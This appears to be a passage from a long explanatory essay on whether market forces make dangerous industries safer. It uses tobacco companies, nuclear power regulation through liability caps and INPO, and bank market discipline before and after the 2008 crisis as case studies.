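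The penalties were light. Government lawyers had asked for $14.5 billion, mostly to help people quit, but the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that an appeals court ruling had prevented the judge from imposing large payments. She ordered the companies to publish corrections, which ran in 2017 and 2018 after years of appeals, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

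Calfee's logic implies that a small company should have published the risk even if its rivals did not, but scaring smokers is profitable only if the company has something safer to sell them. No company had a cancer-free cigarette, though one tobacco executive told Hill & Knowlton in 1953 how wonderful it would be to have the first. A company that said plainly that cigarettes cause cancer would have condemned its own brands too.

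A company that developed a less dangerous cigarette also could not advertise it without admitting that its existing brands were dangerous, and smokers could have used that admission in court. In the 1970s Liggett, the smallest of the six companies, developed a cigarette that used palladium to reduce carcinogens, but never sold it. One of its scientists later testified that Liggett's lawyers had worried about such lawsuits and that Philip Morris had threatened to retaliate. The threat of liability, which usually encourages safer products, may have kept this one off the market.

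Liggett finally broke with the other cigarette companies in the late 1990s by admitting that smoking is addictive and causes cancer. By then it had only about 2% of the market, which fits Calfee's theory that small companies defect first. But its reward was a cheap settlement with the states suing the industry, and its honesty doesn't seem to have won it many customers.

### Did smokers know the risk?

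Viscusi, the economist who studied safety caps, argued that smokers knew smoking was risky and overestimated the risk. In a 1985 survey of about 3,100 Americans, interviewers asked how many of 100 smokers would get lung cancer because they smoked. The average answer was 43 overall and 37 among smokers. Viscusi put the true figure at 5 to 10. Young people gave higher estimates than older people. If he was right, more accurate information would lead more people to smoke.

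Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, replied that we can learn little about the choice a teenager makes from a number given to an interviewer. Young smokers tend to think that the next cigarette is harmless and that they will quit before the damage adds up. In one American study, 32% of high school seniors who smoked a pack a day expected to have quit within five years. When researchers followed up such smokers five or six years later, only 13% had. More than 80% of adult smokers in another survey said they wouldn't start if they could choose again.

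Slovic also questioned the number. When he asked students to divide 100 smokers among several causes of death instead of asking about lung cancer alone, their estimate for lung cancer fell by about half. It was still above Viscusi's figure for the true risk, so Viscusi seems right that most people in the 1980s didn't underestimate lung cancer. Slovic has the better argument on addiction, which matters more because most smokers start in their teens.

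The 1985 survey also came after two decades of official warnings. The share of Americans who told Gallup pollsters that smoking causes cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968. Tobacco companies spent those years disputing the evidence, so their customers' later knowledge can't be credited to the market.

### What reduced smoking

About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965 and just under 10% in 2024, according to federal surveys. Some of the measures that contributed to this decline only informed people, while others raised prices or restricted what smokers and companies could do.

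In the Surgeon General's 1964 report, the best-known piece of information about smoking's harm, a government committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Cigarette sales per head fell 3.5% that year but recovered in 1965 and 1966. From 1967 broadcasters had to give free time to anti-smoking messages, and consumption per adult fell about 7% between 1966 and 1970. Congress then banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from January 1971. The free messages largely disappeared along with the advertisements, and consumption rose about 4% by 1973. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Not Another 50* says that the industry accepted the ban because it would remove most of these messages.

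These immediate effects are small, but information also changed how many people started smoking in later years. Kenneth Warner, a health economist, estimated in 1989 that Americans would have smoked 79% to 89% more in 1987 without the whole antismoking campaign since 1964. His estimate relies on projecting the earlier trend, which may not have continued, and the campaign included higher taxes as well as information.

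The effect of prices is easier to measure, because taxes differ between states and change on known dates. In rich countries, a 10% price increase typically reduces cigarette consumption by about 4%, and young people respond more. Calfee calls the 1953–1954 drop in sales the fastest since the Depression, but in a footnote to his working paper he makes an exception for 1983, when the federal tax doubled from 8 to 16 cents a pack.

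The 1998 settlement also worked largely through prices. The main companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and raised the price of a pack by 45 cents, or about a fifth. Based on how smokers usually respond to price increases, consumption should have fallen by about 8%. It fell by 6.5%, from 465 billion cigarettes in 1998 to 435 billion in 1999. The settlement also restricted advertising and closed the industry's research council. Before the settlement, individual smokers had sued for four decades and collected almost nothing.

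Estimates for other rules are less certain. In a 2002 review, Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz found that the share of workers who smoked was 3.8 percentage points lower in smoke-free workplaces, and that the remaining smokers smoked about three fewer cigarettes a day. Part of this difference may exist because workplaces that ban smoking had fewer committed smokers to begin with. The bans also protect coworkers, whom cigarette companies had no commercial reason to protect. Henry Saffer and Frank Chaloupka compared 22 countries and found that comprehensive advertising bans reduced smoking by roughly 6%, while partial bans did little because companies moved their spending to other media.

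Taxes and bans probably produced the larger measurable drops in smoking, but voters might not have accepted them without the published evidence, hardly any of which came from cigarette companies.

### E-cigarettes and nicotine pouches

Burning tobacco produces most of the poisons in cigarette smoke. E-cigarettes heat a nicotine liquid and nicotine pouches sit under the lip, so neither burns anything. These products gave competitors the safer alternative that was missing in the 1950s.

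They also changed the incentives in Calfee's formula. A company that sells no cigarettes has an s of zero, so it gains from anything that drives smokers toward its product. Swedish Match, which developed the Zyn pouch, had left the cigarette business in 1999. Philip Morris International, which bought Swedish Match in 2022, doesn't sell cigarettes in the United States either.

There is good evidence that e-cigarettes help people quit smoking. A 2025 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found that for every 100 people who tried to quit, about four more succeeded with nicotine e-cigarettes than with products such as patches and gum. In Britain, where health officials encourage smokers to switch, 10.0% of adults vaped and 9.1% smoked, according to official figures published in 2025. People have not used e-cigarettes for long enough to show whether they cause harms that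 take forty years to appear.

American rules are stricter for new nicotine products than for old ones. A 2009 law requires FDA approval for new products but exempts cigarettes already on sale in early 2007. The FDA took almost five years to approve Zyn nicotine pouches, in January 2025, although it let them stay on sale in the meantime. It approved Juul e-cigarettes in July 2025, three years after ordering them off the market. Companies also need permission to tell customers that a product is less harmful than cigarettes. In January 2026 an FDA advisory committee met to consider such a claim for Zyn. The claim is much more plausible for Zyn than for the products at issue in the same argument in 1960.

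The FDA is cautious mainly because of teenagers, many of whom had never smoked. In 2019, after Juul and its competitors made flavored e-cigarettes popular, 27.5% of American high school students had vaped in the previous month. By 2024 the figure had fallen to 7.8%. A 2025 study found that the share of older high school students who had used nicotine pouches in the previous month rose from 1.3% in 2023 to 2.6% in 2024.

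Rules that protect teenagers may keep some adults smoking. In a 2024 study, Abigail Friedman and colleagues compared states that restricted flavored e-cigarettes with states that didn't. They found that daily vaping among people aged 18 to 29 fell by 3.6 percentage points, but daily smoking rose by 2.2 points. If that estimate is right, the restrictions probably did more harm than good in this age group, because cigarettes are much more dangerous than e-cigarettes.

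## Nuclear power: limited liability and shared reputation

Electricity from a badly run reactor is identical to electricity from a well-run one, so customers cannot reward the safer plant. The people most at risk from a reactor are its neighbors, who may not buy its power. Any market pressure on a reactor's owner therefore has to come from insurers, investors and the owners of other reactors.

### Why insurers would not cover a reactor

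Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but few came forward. *Nuclear Energy*, an article from the Casualty Actuarial Society, reports that the average person associated atomic energy with the bomb. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) reports that utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance.

Insurers normally set premiums by counting past accidents among many customers. In the 1950s they had no reactor accidents to count and only a few possible customers, whose premiums would take many decades to pay for one disaster. A government study in 1957 estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. Even after pooling their money, insurers offered only $60 million per reactor, less than 1% of the estimated damage.

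The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of federal money to private insurance and capped the owner's liability at the total, $560 million. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) describes how the industry later replaced the government's share. Under a 1975 amendment, every owner of a large reactor must help pay if an accident at any plant costs more than the private insurance covers. By late 1982 there were enough reactors for the owners' required contributions and the private insurance to exceed $560 million together, which ended federal coverage for large reactors.

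| Who pays after an accident | 1957 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $60 million | $500 million |
| Federal government | $500 million | nothing |
| All reactor owners together | nothing | $15.8 billion |
| Cap on liability | $560 million | $16.3 billion |

The 2025 figures come from the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. For each of 95 reactors, the operator owes up to $158 million, plus a 5% surcharge if that isn't enough. Victims depend on Congress for any compensation beyond the cap. The damage from the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan exceeded $200 billion, about twelve times the American cap.

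### What a cap does to an owner's incentive

Suppose a $40 million upgrade lowers the chance of a disaster over a reactor's remaining life from 4 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The disaster would do $200 billion of damage to other people and destroy the owner's $5 billion plant. To the owner, the upgrade is worth 0.002 times whatever the owner would lose in the disaster.

| Owner's position | Most it can lose | Value of the upgrade to the owner | Does it pay $40 million? |
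|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, can pay for everything | $205 billion | $410 million | yes |
| No cap, $30 billion of assets | $30 billion | $60 million | yes |
| No cap, $10 billion of assets | $10 billion | $20 million | no |
| Today's cap, one reactor | $5.2 billion | $10 million | no |

The cap changes the decision of the company with $30 billion, but the company with $10 billion would skip the upgrade anyway, because it can't lose more than it owns. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, uses this point to defend caps. If the law sets the cap well above what the company could pay and requires insurance, the cap makes the company only slightly less careful, and victims collect more. In the example, they could collect $16.3 billion instead of at most $10 billion.

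A liability cap should distort spending on containment more than spending on prevention. An owner that prevents a meltdown saves its own plant, but a stronger containment building, which keeps radiation in after a meltdown, helps only once the plant is lost. Under today's rules, it would save the owner of one reactor at most $166 million. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)* cites a book in which Kenneth Bergeron describes this pattern among owners of reactors with small containment buildings, who paid for costly measures to prevent meltdowns but were reluctant to improve the containment. The organization is a longtime critic of the industry, and prevention may simply have been the better use of the money.

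Critics say the cap subsidizes risk. *Nuclear Power* (2026), from AIER, a free-market research institute, argues that the government should be neutral between energy sources and leave insurance and safety to the market. On this view, the insurers' reluctance was useful information, which Congress overrode. Supporters reply that there would be no nuclear industry without the cap. Both sides can be right, and they disagree partly about the size of the subsidy. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it in 1990 at about $22 million per reactor per year, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated it in 2008 at $600,000. Such estimates depend on the probability of accidents that have rarely happened.

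Insurers may have judged that probability better than the government did. A 1981 study that Trout cites inferred from their premiums that they were assuming one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years. The official estimate was one in 20,000. In 1992 the NRC compared both figures with actual accidents, and the insurers' figure was closer. Insurers add a margin for uncertainty, so their premiums probably overstated the risk they expected, which is a safer error than understating it.

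### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and Arceneaux and colleagues report no detectable effects on anyone's health.

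The same kind of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake before correcting it. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to warn its other customers, but it never did.

President Carter appointed a commission chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It concluded that the main problem was people rather than equipment. Operators had poor training and confusing instruments, and managers had come to believe that their plants were safe enough. The commission criticized the NRC just as strongly and said the agency had become so absorbed in detailed regulations that everyone treated compliance as safety. The commission wanted the industry to set and police its own standards.

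Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, far below the cap. The cleanup took 12 years and cost $973 million. The owner had only $300 million of property insurance and nearly went bankrupt. Other owners could see what a meltdown might cost them even if it injured nobody.

### How INPO works

The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Through it, nuclear companies regulate themselves by setting safety rules and enforcing them on one another. Its inspectors, who include engineers on loan from other plants, visit every American nuclear plant. INPO had carried out more than 1,200 inspections by 2010, according to *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk in the Financial Services* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012).

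INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president showed the grades, with names, to a closed meeting of the companies' chief executives. One executive recalled that those with top grades looked proud, while those with 4s and 5s had to sit through a frank discussion of their problems. He called it "management by embarrassment".

The public never sees INPO's grades. INPO at first circulated its written reports throughout the industry, but executives worried about what the reports might expose, and the inspectors softened their language. When INPO began sending each report only to the plant's owner, the criticism became blunter. Crash-test ratings, by contrast, need to be public, because a carmaker gains or loses only when buyers see the result.

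Insurance makes it hard for an owner to leave INPO. Since Three Mile Island, the NRC has required owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance for each site, and the only seller is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that the owners control. It requires INPO membership and charges less for plants with good grades. The discount probably matters less than the membership rule. Liability insurers also add surcharges after their own inspections, but the liability premium for a single-reactor site is only about $1.1 million a year. A 10% surcharge would be $110,000, which a large reactor can earn in a few hours.

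The best-known test of INPO's power came at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO repeatedly told the owner, Philadelphia Electric, that its managers weren't enforcing standards, and little changed. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators were sleeping on duty and shut the plant. INPO then sent its criticism to the company's board as well as to the NRC, and the top executives left. The board replaced them only after private pressure had failed for years and the regulator had closed the plant, though Taylor and Wolak present the case as proof that INPO can enforce its recommendations.

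### Why the owners policed one another

Joseph Rees, a political scientist, studied INPO for his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. The title comes from Walter McCarthy, who ran Detroit Edison and told other chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". The executives feared that one more meltdown could lead the public to demand the closure of every reactor. Airlines also share a reputation, but people who stop trusting nuclear power can switch more easily than people who stop trusting airlines, because coal and gas provide the same electricity.

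Rees also credits the industry's small size and the many INPO officials from the nuclear Navy, who brought its strict habits with them. Most owners were local monopolies at the time, so they didn't lose customers by helping another plant. A company that ignored INPO could expect trouble from the NRC, which Rees compares to a gorilla in the closet.

Devanney, a critic of the NRC, gives a more financial explanation, which is that the Price-Anderson Act had made reactor owners insure one another. This fits today's rules better than those of 1979, when an owner owed at most $5 million for each of its reactors if another owner had an accident. Losing a reactor to a public backlash would have cost far more.

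The oil industry shows how much these conditions matter. A spill at one company doesn't stop drivers from buying fuel from the others. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, set up after the 2010 disaster, recommended an organization like INPO for oil companies. It also found that their trade association had for years opposed a rule requiring every company to have a complete safety-management system. It concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but can't replace it.

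American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by the late 2000s, as Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports. Unplanned outages also became less frequent, especially at the plants that started with the most. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the worst plants had the most room to improve, and the NRC tightened its rules and stationed inspectors at every plant in the same years.

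### Reactors sold to competitive generators

Around 2000, utilities in many states sold their reactors to companies that sell electricity at market prices. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their reasonable costs. Because the new owners kept any money they saved by cutting costs, some policymakers worried that they would neglect safety.

Utilities sold about half of all American reactors. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes in emergency shutdowns, fires, serious rule violations and workers' radiation doses at the sold reactors with changes at the rest, and found that safety had improved at the sold ones. In an article for LSE (2014), she wrote more cautiously that their record was "if anything, better".

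A later paper, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected problems in the data on emergency shutdowns and found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. The studies show no sign that the sales made reactors less safe, but the evidence that they made them safer is weak.

Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and consolidation had raised the reactors' output by about 10%, mostly by reducing the time they spent shut down. They valued the extra output at roughly $2.5 billion a year. The buyers often ran many reactors already, so their experience may explain part of the gain.

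A fault that stops a reactor also stops its income, so it makes sense that safety and output held up together. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $50 per megawatt-hour and spends $15 to produce it loses $840,000 each day it is off, which gives its owner good reason to replace a pump before it fails.

Rare disasters are different because an owner can profit from taking a risk even when the expected damage to everyone exceeds the profit. Suppose inspectors want to shut that reactor for a week to look for a crack, and running it for that week instead adds a 1 in 20,000 chance of the disaster in the earlier example. Waiting earns the owner $5.9 million and adds about $260,000 to its own expected losses, so it waits, although the expected damage to everyone is over $10 million. Owners gain even more by waiting when power is scarce. Taylor and Wolak note that prices in Texas reached $3,000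 per megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011. At that price, a reactor this size could have earned nearly $3 million an hour. Some buyers also hold each reactor in a separate company with few other assets, so the parent company might escape much of the cost of a disaster.

In late 2001 the NRC wanted the Davis-Besse plant to shut down by the end of the year so that workers could look for cracks, but the owner persuaded the agency to wait until February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the cooling water. The corrosion had been spreading for years without stopping production, and neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed it.

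### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami about 14 meters high flooded the backup power supply at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), had prepared for waves of about 6 meters. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers had used a government earthquake assessment to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters. Managers asked for more research instead of building defenses, and TEPCO gave the regulator the figure four days before the disaster. Japanese courts have disagreed about whether the estimate was reliable enough to oblige TEPCO's executives to act.

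TEPCO had deceived the regulator before. In 2002 it admitted falsifying inspection records to hide cracks in its reactors, and its chairman and president resigned. An American inspector had reported the deception two years earlier, and Japanese officials had passed his name to TEPCO.

In 2012 an inquiry set up by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident "profoundly manmade". It found regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator served the companies it was supposed to supervise. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it had let companies put off expensive precautions. In the early 1990s another official body had asked power companies to write the explanation of why Japan didn't need to plan for a long power failure. Such a failure disabled the plant's cooling in 2011.

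Japanese law put no cap on TEPCO's liability, yet the company still didn't build a higher seawall at Fukushima. This suggests that removing the American cap would do less for safety than its critics hope. TEPCO couldn't have paid the full cost of the accident, and the government rescued it and took control in 2012.

Shared reputation didn't protect the public either. Japan's power companies also depended on one another's safety, since every reactor in the country eventually shut down after the Fukushima accident. But companies that share a reputation can protect it by fixing dangers or by denying them, as the cigarette companies did, and in Japan a weak regulator made denial easier. Tohoku Electric was more careful. Its Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima was, but it shut down safely. Decades earlier, one of the company's engineers had insisted on building it nearly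 15 meters above the sea.

### Deaths from too much caution

Rules that make nuclear power expensive can also cause deaths if utilities burn coal instead. By one widely used set of estimates, coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution. Gas causes about 3 and nuclear power 0.03, including the deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. A coal plant with the same output would cause about 200 deaths a year, or 4,000 in twenty years. The World Health Organization estimates that Chernobyl will eventually cause up to 4,000 deaths. Modern coal plants with good filters are less deadly than this, and some estimates for Chernobyl are much higher, but neither correction seems large enough to reverse the ranking.

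Edson Severnini's 2017 study examined what happened after the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, shut two nuclear plants in 1985 because the NRC had raised safety concerns. Coal replaced most of the lost power. Air pollution rose near the coal plants, and babies born in the most affected places weighed less. People blame nuclear regulators for an accident but not for deaths from the power source used instead, and drug regulators face a similar imbalance.

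It is harder to say how much of the cost of nuclear power is due to regulation. Cohen (1979) found that public participation in licensing had raised plant costs considerably, because the NRC couldn't settle how much risk was acceptable and opponents could keep reopening the question. But Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that over half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from items such as engineering and supervision, and that safety rules could explain only some of this. Utilities had also begun canceling reactors before Three Mile Island, as interest rates rose and demand for electricity slowed.

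Slow licensing may have produced some safety too. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that reactors whose operating licenses took longer to review went on to have fewer reportable safety events. Reviewers may have found real faults in the extra time, although these reactors could also have differed in other ways.

### Faster licensing in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months of an application and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. He also told it to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation adds to the risk of cancer. In June he dismissed one of its commissioners. The agency was already getting faster. In December 2025 its staff finished the safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming, which took 18 months instead of the scheduled 27.

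According to a July 2026 paper from the Energy Innovation Reform Project, recent reforms show signs of working, but further changes could slow decisions for years while the NRC and the companies learn new procedures. The Department of Energy is letting companies build test reactors without an NRC license. NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had rewritten its safety rules for these reactors without telling the public and had cut hundreds of pages.

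Some of the old rules may well have caused more deaths than they prevented. But if Rees is right that owners listen to INPO, the industry's own inspection body, partly because they fear the NRC, a weaker NRC would also weaken INPO.

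## Banks: investors as monitors of risk before and after 2008

Depositors lend money to their bank and can lose whatever they hold above the insured limit if it fails. Pension funds and insurers that buy the bank's bonds can also lose money, and they employ analysts to judge borrowers. If investors can make any industry careful without rules, they should be able to do so in banking.

Economists call it market discipline when depositors, lenders and shareholders restrain a bank's risk-taking by charging more or withdrawing money. Suppose a bank starts lending to property developers who may not repay. Its own lenders notice and ask for 6% interest instead of 5%, or take their money elsewhere when their loans come due. Lending to the developers is now less profitable, so the bank does less of it.

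Bliss and Flannery (2001), in *Market Discipline in the Governance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies*, divide market discipline into monitoring and influence. Monitoring means that investors understand changes in a bank's condition, so the prices of its shares and bonds soon reflect them. Influence means that managers respond to a fall in those prices by fixing the problem. Evidence of monitoring doesn't establish influence, because a bank's bonds can lose value for months while its managers change nothing.

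### Why shareholders may want more risk

Shareholders of a heavily indebted bank can gain from risks that its creditors bear. Suppose a bank has assets of $100 billion and owes $96 billion, leaving $4 billion for shareholders. If we ignore interest, the bank can make safe loans, which will still be worth $100 billion in a year, or risky loans, which have an equal chance of being worth $108 billion or $88 billion.

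| $ billion | Safe loans | Risky loans, good year | Risky loans, bad year | Risky loans, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the loans | 100 | 108 | 88 | 98 |
| Creditors receive | 96 | 96 | 88 | 92 |
| Shareholders receive | 4 | 12 | 0 | 6 |

The risky loans are worth $2 billion less on average, but shareholders are $2 billion better off with them because shareholders keep the whole profit in a good year and can't lose more than their $4 billion in a bad one. If the bank owed only $80 billion, shareholders would get $20 billion from the safe loans and an average of $18 billion from the risky ones, so they would prefer the safe loans.

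Creditors who see the danger can prevent it by making the bank promise them $104 billion if it makes the risky loans, because they would receive only $88 billion in a bad year. Shareholders would then average $2 billion from the risky loans, so they would choose the safe ones.

If the government guarantees the debt, creditors have no reason to ask for more than $96 billion, and taxpayers bear the loss. If creditors instead wrongly thought that a bad year had a 1% chance, they would ask for $96.08 billion. Because guarantees and misplaced confidence lead to nearly the same price, economists can't tell from low borrowing costs alone which was to blame for the 2008 crisis.

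### Evidence that depositors and bondholders notice risk

*Market Discipline*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, explains that fully insured depositors have no reason to monitor their bank. Researchers therefore look mainly at uninsured deposits. *Market Discipline by Thrift Depositors* (Park and Peristiani, 1998) found that riskier American savings institutions paid higher interest rates but attracted fewer uninsured deposits. An institution that raised its rates only to grow should have attracted more deposits, so the combination suggests that depositors were avoiding risk. *Market discipline by depositors* found the same pattern in large deposits at American banks in the late 1980s.

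*Do Depositors Punish Banks for Bad Behavior?* (Martinez Peria and Schmukler, 2001) found that depositors in Argentina, Chile and Mexico also withdrew money from risky banks and demanded higher rates. Deposit insurance didn't seem to weaken this response. An earlier version of the paper, with the same title, found the response even among small, insured depositors. They may not have trusted the insurance, since the Argentine government had converted many people's deposits into ten-year bonds in 1990.

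A bank in serious trouble may be unable to raise uninsured money at any reasonable price, according to *Depositor Discipline at Failing Banks*, a study of New England banks. But it can sometimes attract insured deposits instead. Christopher Martin, Manju Puri and Alexander Ufier examined the daily account records of a failing American bank and found that new insured deposits had largely replaced the uninsured ones that left.

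Holders of a bank's subordinated bonds should be especially alert to its risks, because if the bank fails they are repaid only after depositors and other lenders, and unlike shareholders they gain nothing extra from a good year. In the early 1980s, though, they had little reason to worry. When depositors fled Continental Illinois in 1984, the government guaranteed all the bank's creditors and put money into its parent company, which also protected the parent's bondholders. Studies of that period found no clear link between a bank's riskiness and the interest it paid on subordinated bonds.

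Later in the decade the government became less willing to protect bondholders, and riskier banks began to pay more to borrow. In *Evidence of Bank Market Discipline in Subordinated Debenture Yields*, Flannery and Sorescu (1996) concluded that investors had responded rationally to the change in policy and could distinguish between the risks of different large banks. They added that this didn't show that market discipline could control a bank.

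The evidence that investors influence managers is much weaker. Bliss and Flannery followed 107 American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, between 1986 and 1998. They tested whether falls in share and bond prices led managers to change things like dividends, staffing and borrowing, and whether those changes then pleased investors. They found no clear beneficial influence, and the few responses they could detect seemed to make matters worse. Supervisors often intervene first, which may leave investors with little to do. *Do stock markets discipline US bank holding companies* (Baele, De Bruyckere and colleagues, 2014), however, found that managers do adjust their strategy after the stock market signals that their bank is risky.

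Regulators turned to market discipline while economists still disagreed about it. The Basel II rules, which bank supervisors from the major economies agreed in 2004, made it the third "pillar", after minimum capital and supervision. In practice, this pillar required banks to publish more about their risks. That could help investors monitor banks, but it was still unclear whether managers would respond.

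Investors also rely on supervisors for some of their information. DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues (2001) found in *The Information Content of Bank Exam Ratings and Subordinated Debt Prices* that government examinations of banks uncovered facts that bond prices didn't immediately reflect. According to *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*, small bank holding companies lost market value when the Federal Reserve unexpectedly reduced their reporting requirements, which suggests that their shareholders found the Fed's checks useful.

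### What failed before 2008

A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults, so its price shows how likely investors think a default is. In early 2007, insuring $10 million of a large American bank's debt cost roughly $10,000 to $20,000 a year. If creditors expect to recover 40% of their money after a default, a price of $15,000 implies a 1 in 400 chance of default each year. These prices had been falling for several years and were near their lowest just before the crisis. By the end of September 2008, Bear Stearns had needed a rescue, Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, and Washington Mutual had become the largest bank failure in American history.

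Much of the danger lay in securities backed by home loans to people with poor credit. Banks pooled thousands of these mortgages and sold claims on the payments, with the junior claims absorbing losses first. Rating agencies such as Moody's gave most of the senior claims their top rating, triple-A. The issuers paid for the ratings and could take their business to another agency, so an agency could lose a customer by being strict. Car insurers, by contrast, lose money if their crash tests rate a dangerous car too highly.

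The ratings depended on how likely mortgages were to default together. Suppose two mortgages each have a 10% chance of defaulting, and a senior claim loses money only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is 1%. If the same fall in house prices would cause both, the chance is 10%. Rating agencies had little experience of a national fall in house prices and treated it as very unlikely. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

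The payments may also have influenced the ratings. John Griffin and Dragon Tang studied 916 collateralized debt obligations, securities that often repackaged claims on mortgages. They found that a leading agency often rated more of a deal triple-A than its own model justified. The deals where it exceeded the model by the most later suffered the worst downgrades.

Capital rules made high ratings valuable even to a bank that doubted them. American banks generally had to hold $4 million of capital, meaning money from shareholders rather than creditors, against $100 million of ordinary mortgages. They needed only $1.6 million if they instead held $100 million of triple-A securities backed by the same mortgages. *Subordinated Debt and Bank Capital Reform*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, warned in 2000 that banks had become very good at avoiding the intent of capital rules, and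 recommended more subordinated debt as a remedy.

Investment banks paid for many of these securities with very short-term loans. At the end of 2007 Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion of equity and $383.6 billion of liabilities, and it was borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight. Its overnight lenders held securities as collateral and could refuse to renew their loans the next morning, so they had little reason to study the firm closely. But if they all refused at once, the bank would fail.

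When lenders began to doubt the collateral, they demanded more of it. Gary Gorton and Andrew Metrick found that in early 2007 a bank could borrow almost the full value of its securities, but by late 2008 only about 55% of the value of many of them. Banks had to sell assets to make up the difference, which pushed down the prices of similar assets at other banks. A lender that withdrew early didn't bear the losses it caused at other banks.

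Many lenders also had reason to expect a rescue. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns, and Bear's creditors lost nothing. Anyone lending to Lehman that summer could hope for the same treatment, but in September the government let Lehman fail. The next day it rescued AIG, an insurer that had sold credit default swaps on mortgage securities and couldn't meet its obligations.

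### Greenspan's testimony

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, was among the best-known believers in market discipline. In *Testimony of Dr. Alan Greenspan*, Greenspan (2008) told a US House committee that he was in "a state of shocked disbelief" that lenders' self-interest had not protected their shareholders. He called lenders' surveillance of one another a central pillar of financial markets and said it had failed. According to CBS News' *Greenspan*, he also admitted finding "a flaw in the model" by which he understood the world.

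Greenspan blamed investors for trusting the ratings, and mortgage packagers for selling securities so quickly that they had no reason to check the loans. He said risk models had failed because they mostly used data from two good decades. He wanted packagers to keep part of what they sold so that they would share any losses.

He remained skeptical of regulation in general. According to the transcript published by the U.S. Congress, he said that the markets had already punished the people responsible. He also argued that regulators have to forecast which products will go bad, and that being right 60% of the time is exceptionally good. Christopher Cox, then head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, replied that the rules had large gaps. For example, nobody regulated the $58 trillion market in credit default swaps.

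Greenspan's point about forecasting is a good argument against asking regulators to pick out bad loans, but a weaker one against capital requirements. The bank in the earlier example can survive a bad year if shareholders have put in $20 billion, whether or not anyone predicted the bad year. Greenspan himself said that capital requirements would have been much higher if the models had included periods of stress.

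### Did bank executives know they were gambling?

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis*, found that bank chief executives did not reduce their holdings of their own banks' shares before or during the crisis, and that they suffered very large losses. If they had knowingly gambled with other people's money, they should have sold their shares before the crash. James Cayne of Bear Stearns owned shares worth about $1 billion in early 2007 and sold them for $61 million in March 2008.

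The study covered 95 banks, according to the World Bank's *CEO pay at banks is not to blame for the credit crisis*. Banks whose chief executives' interests were closest to their shareholders' did no better in the crisis, and perhaps did worse. This fits the balance-sheet example, in which shareholders prefer the risky loans. But it doesn't explain why the chief executives kept their shares until they had lost so much. It seems more likely that they misjudged the risk.

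Bhagat and Bolton (2011) argue the opposite, that executives' pay led them to take excessive risks at the expense of long-term shareholders. The chiefs' losses are weaker evidence against this view once their earlier income is included. Lucian Bebchuk and two colleagues calculated that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives at Bear Stearns together took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman about $1 billion. An executive could therefore lose heavily in 2008 and still be far richer than if the bank had been cautious.

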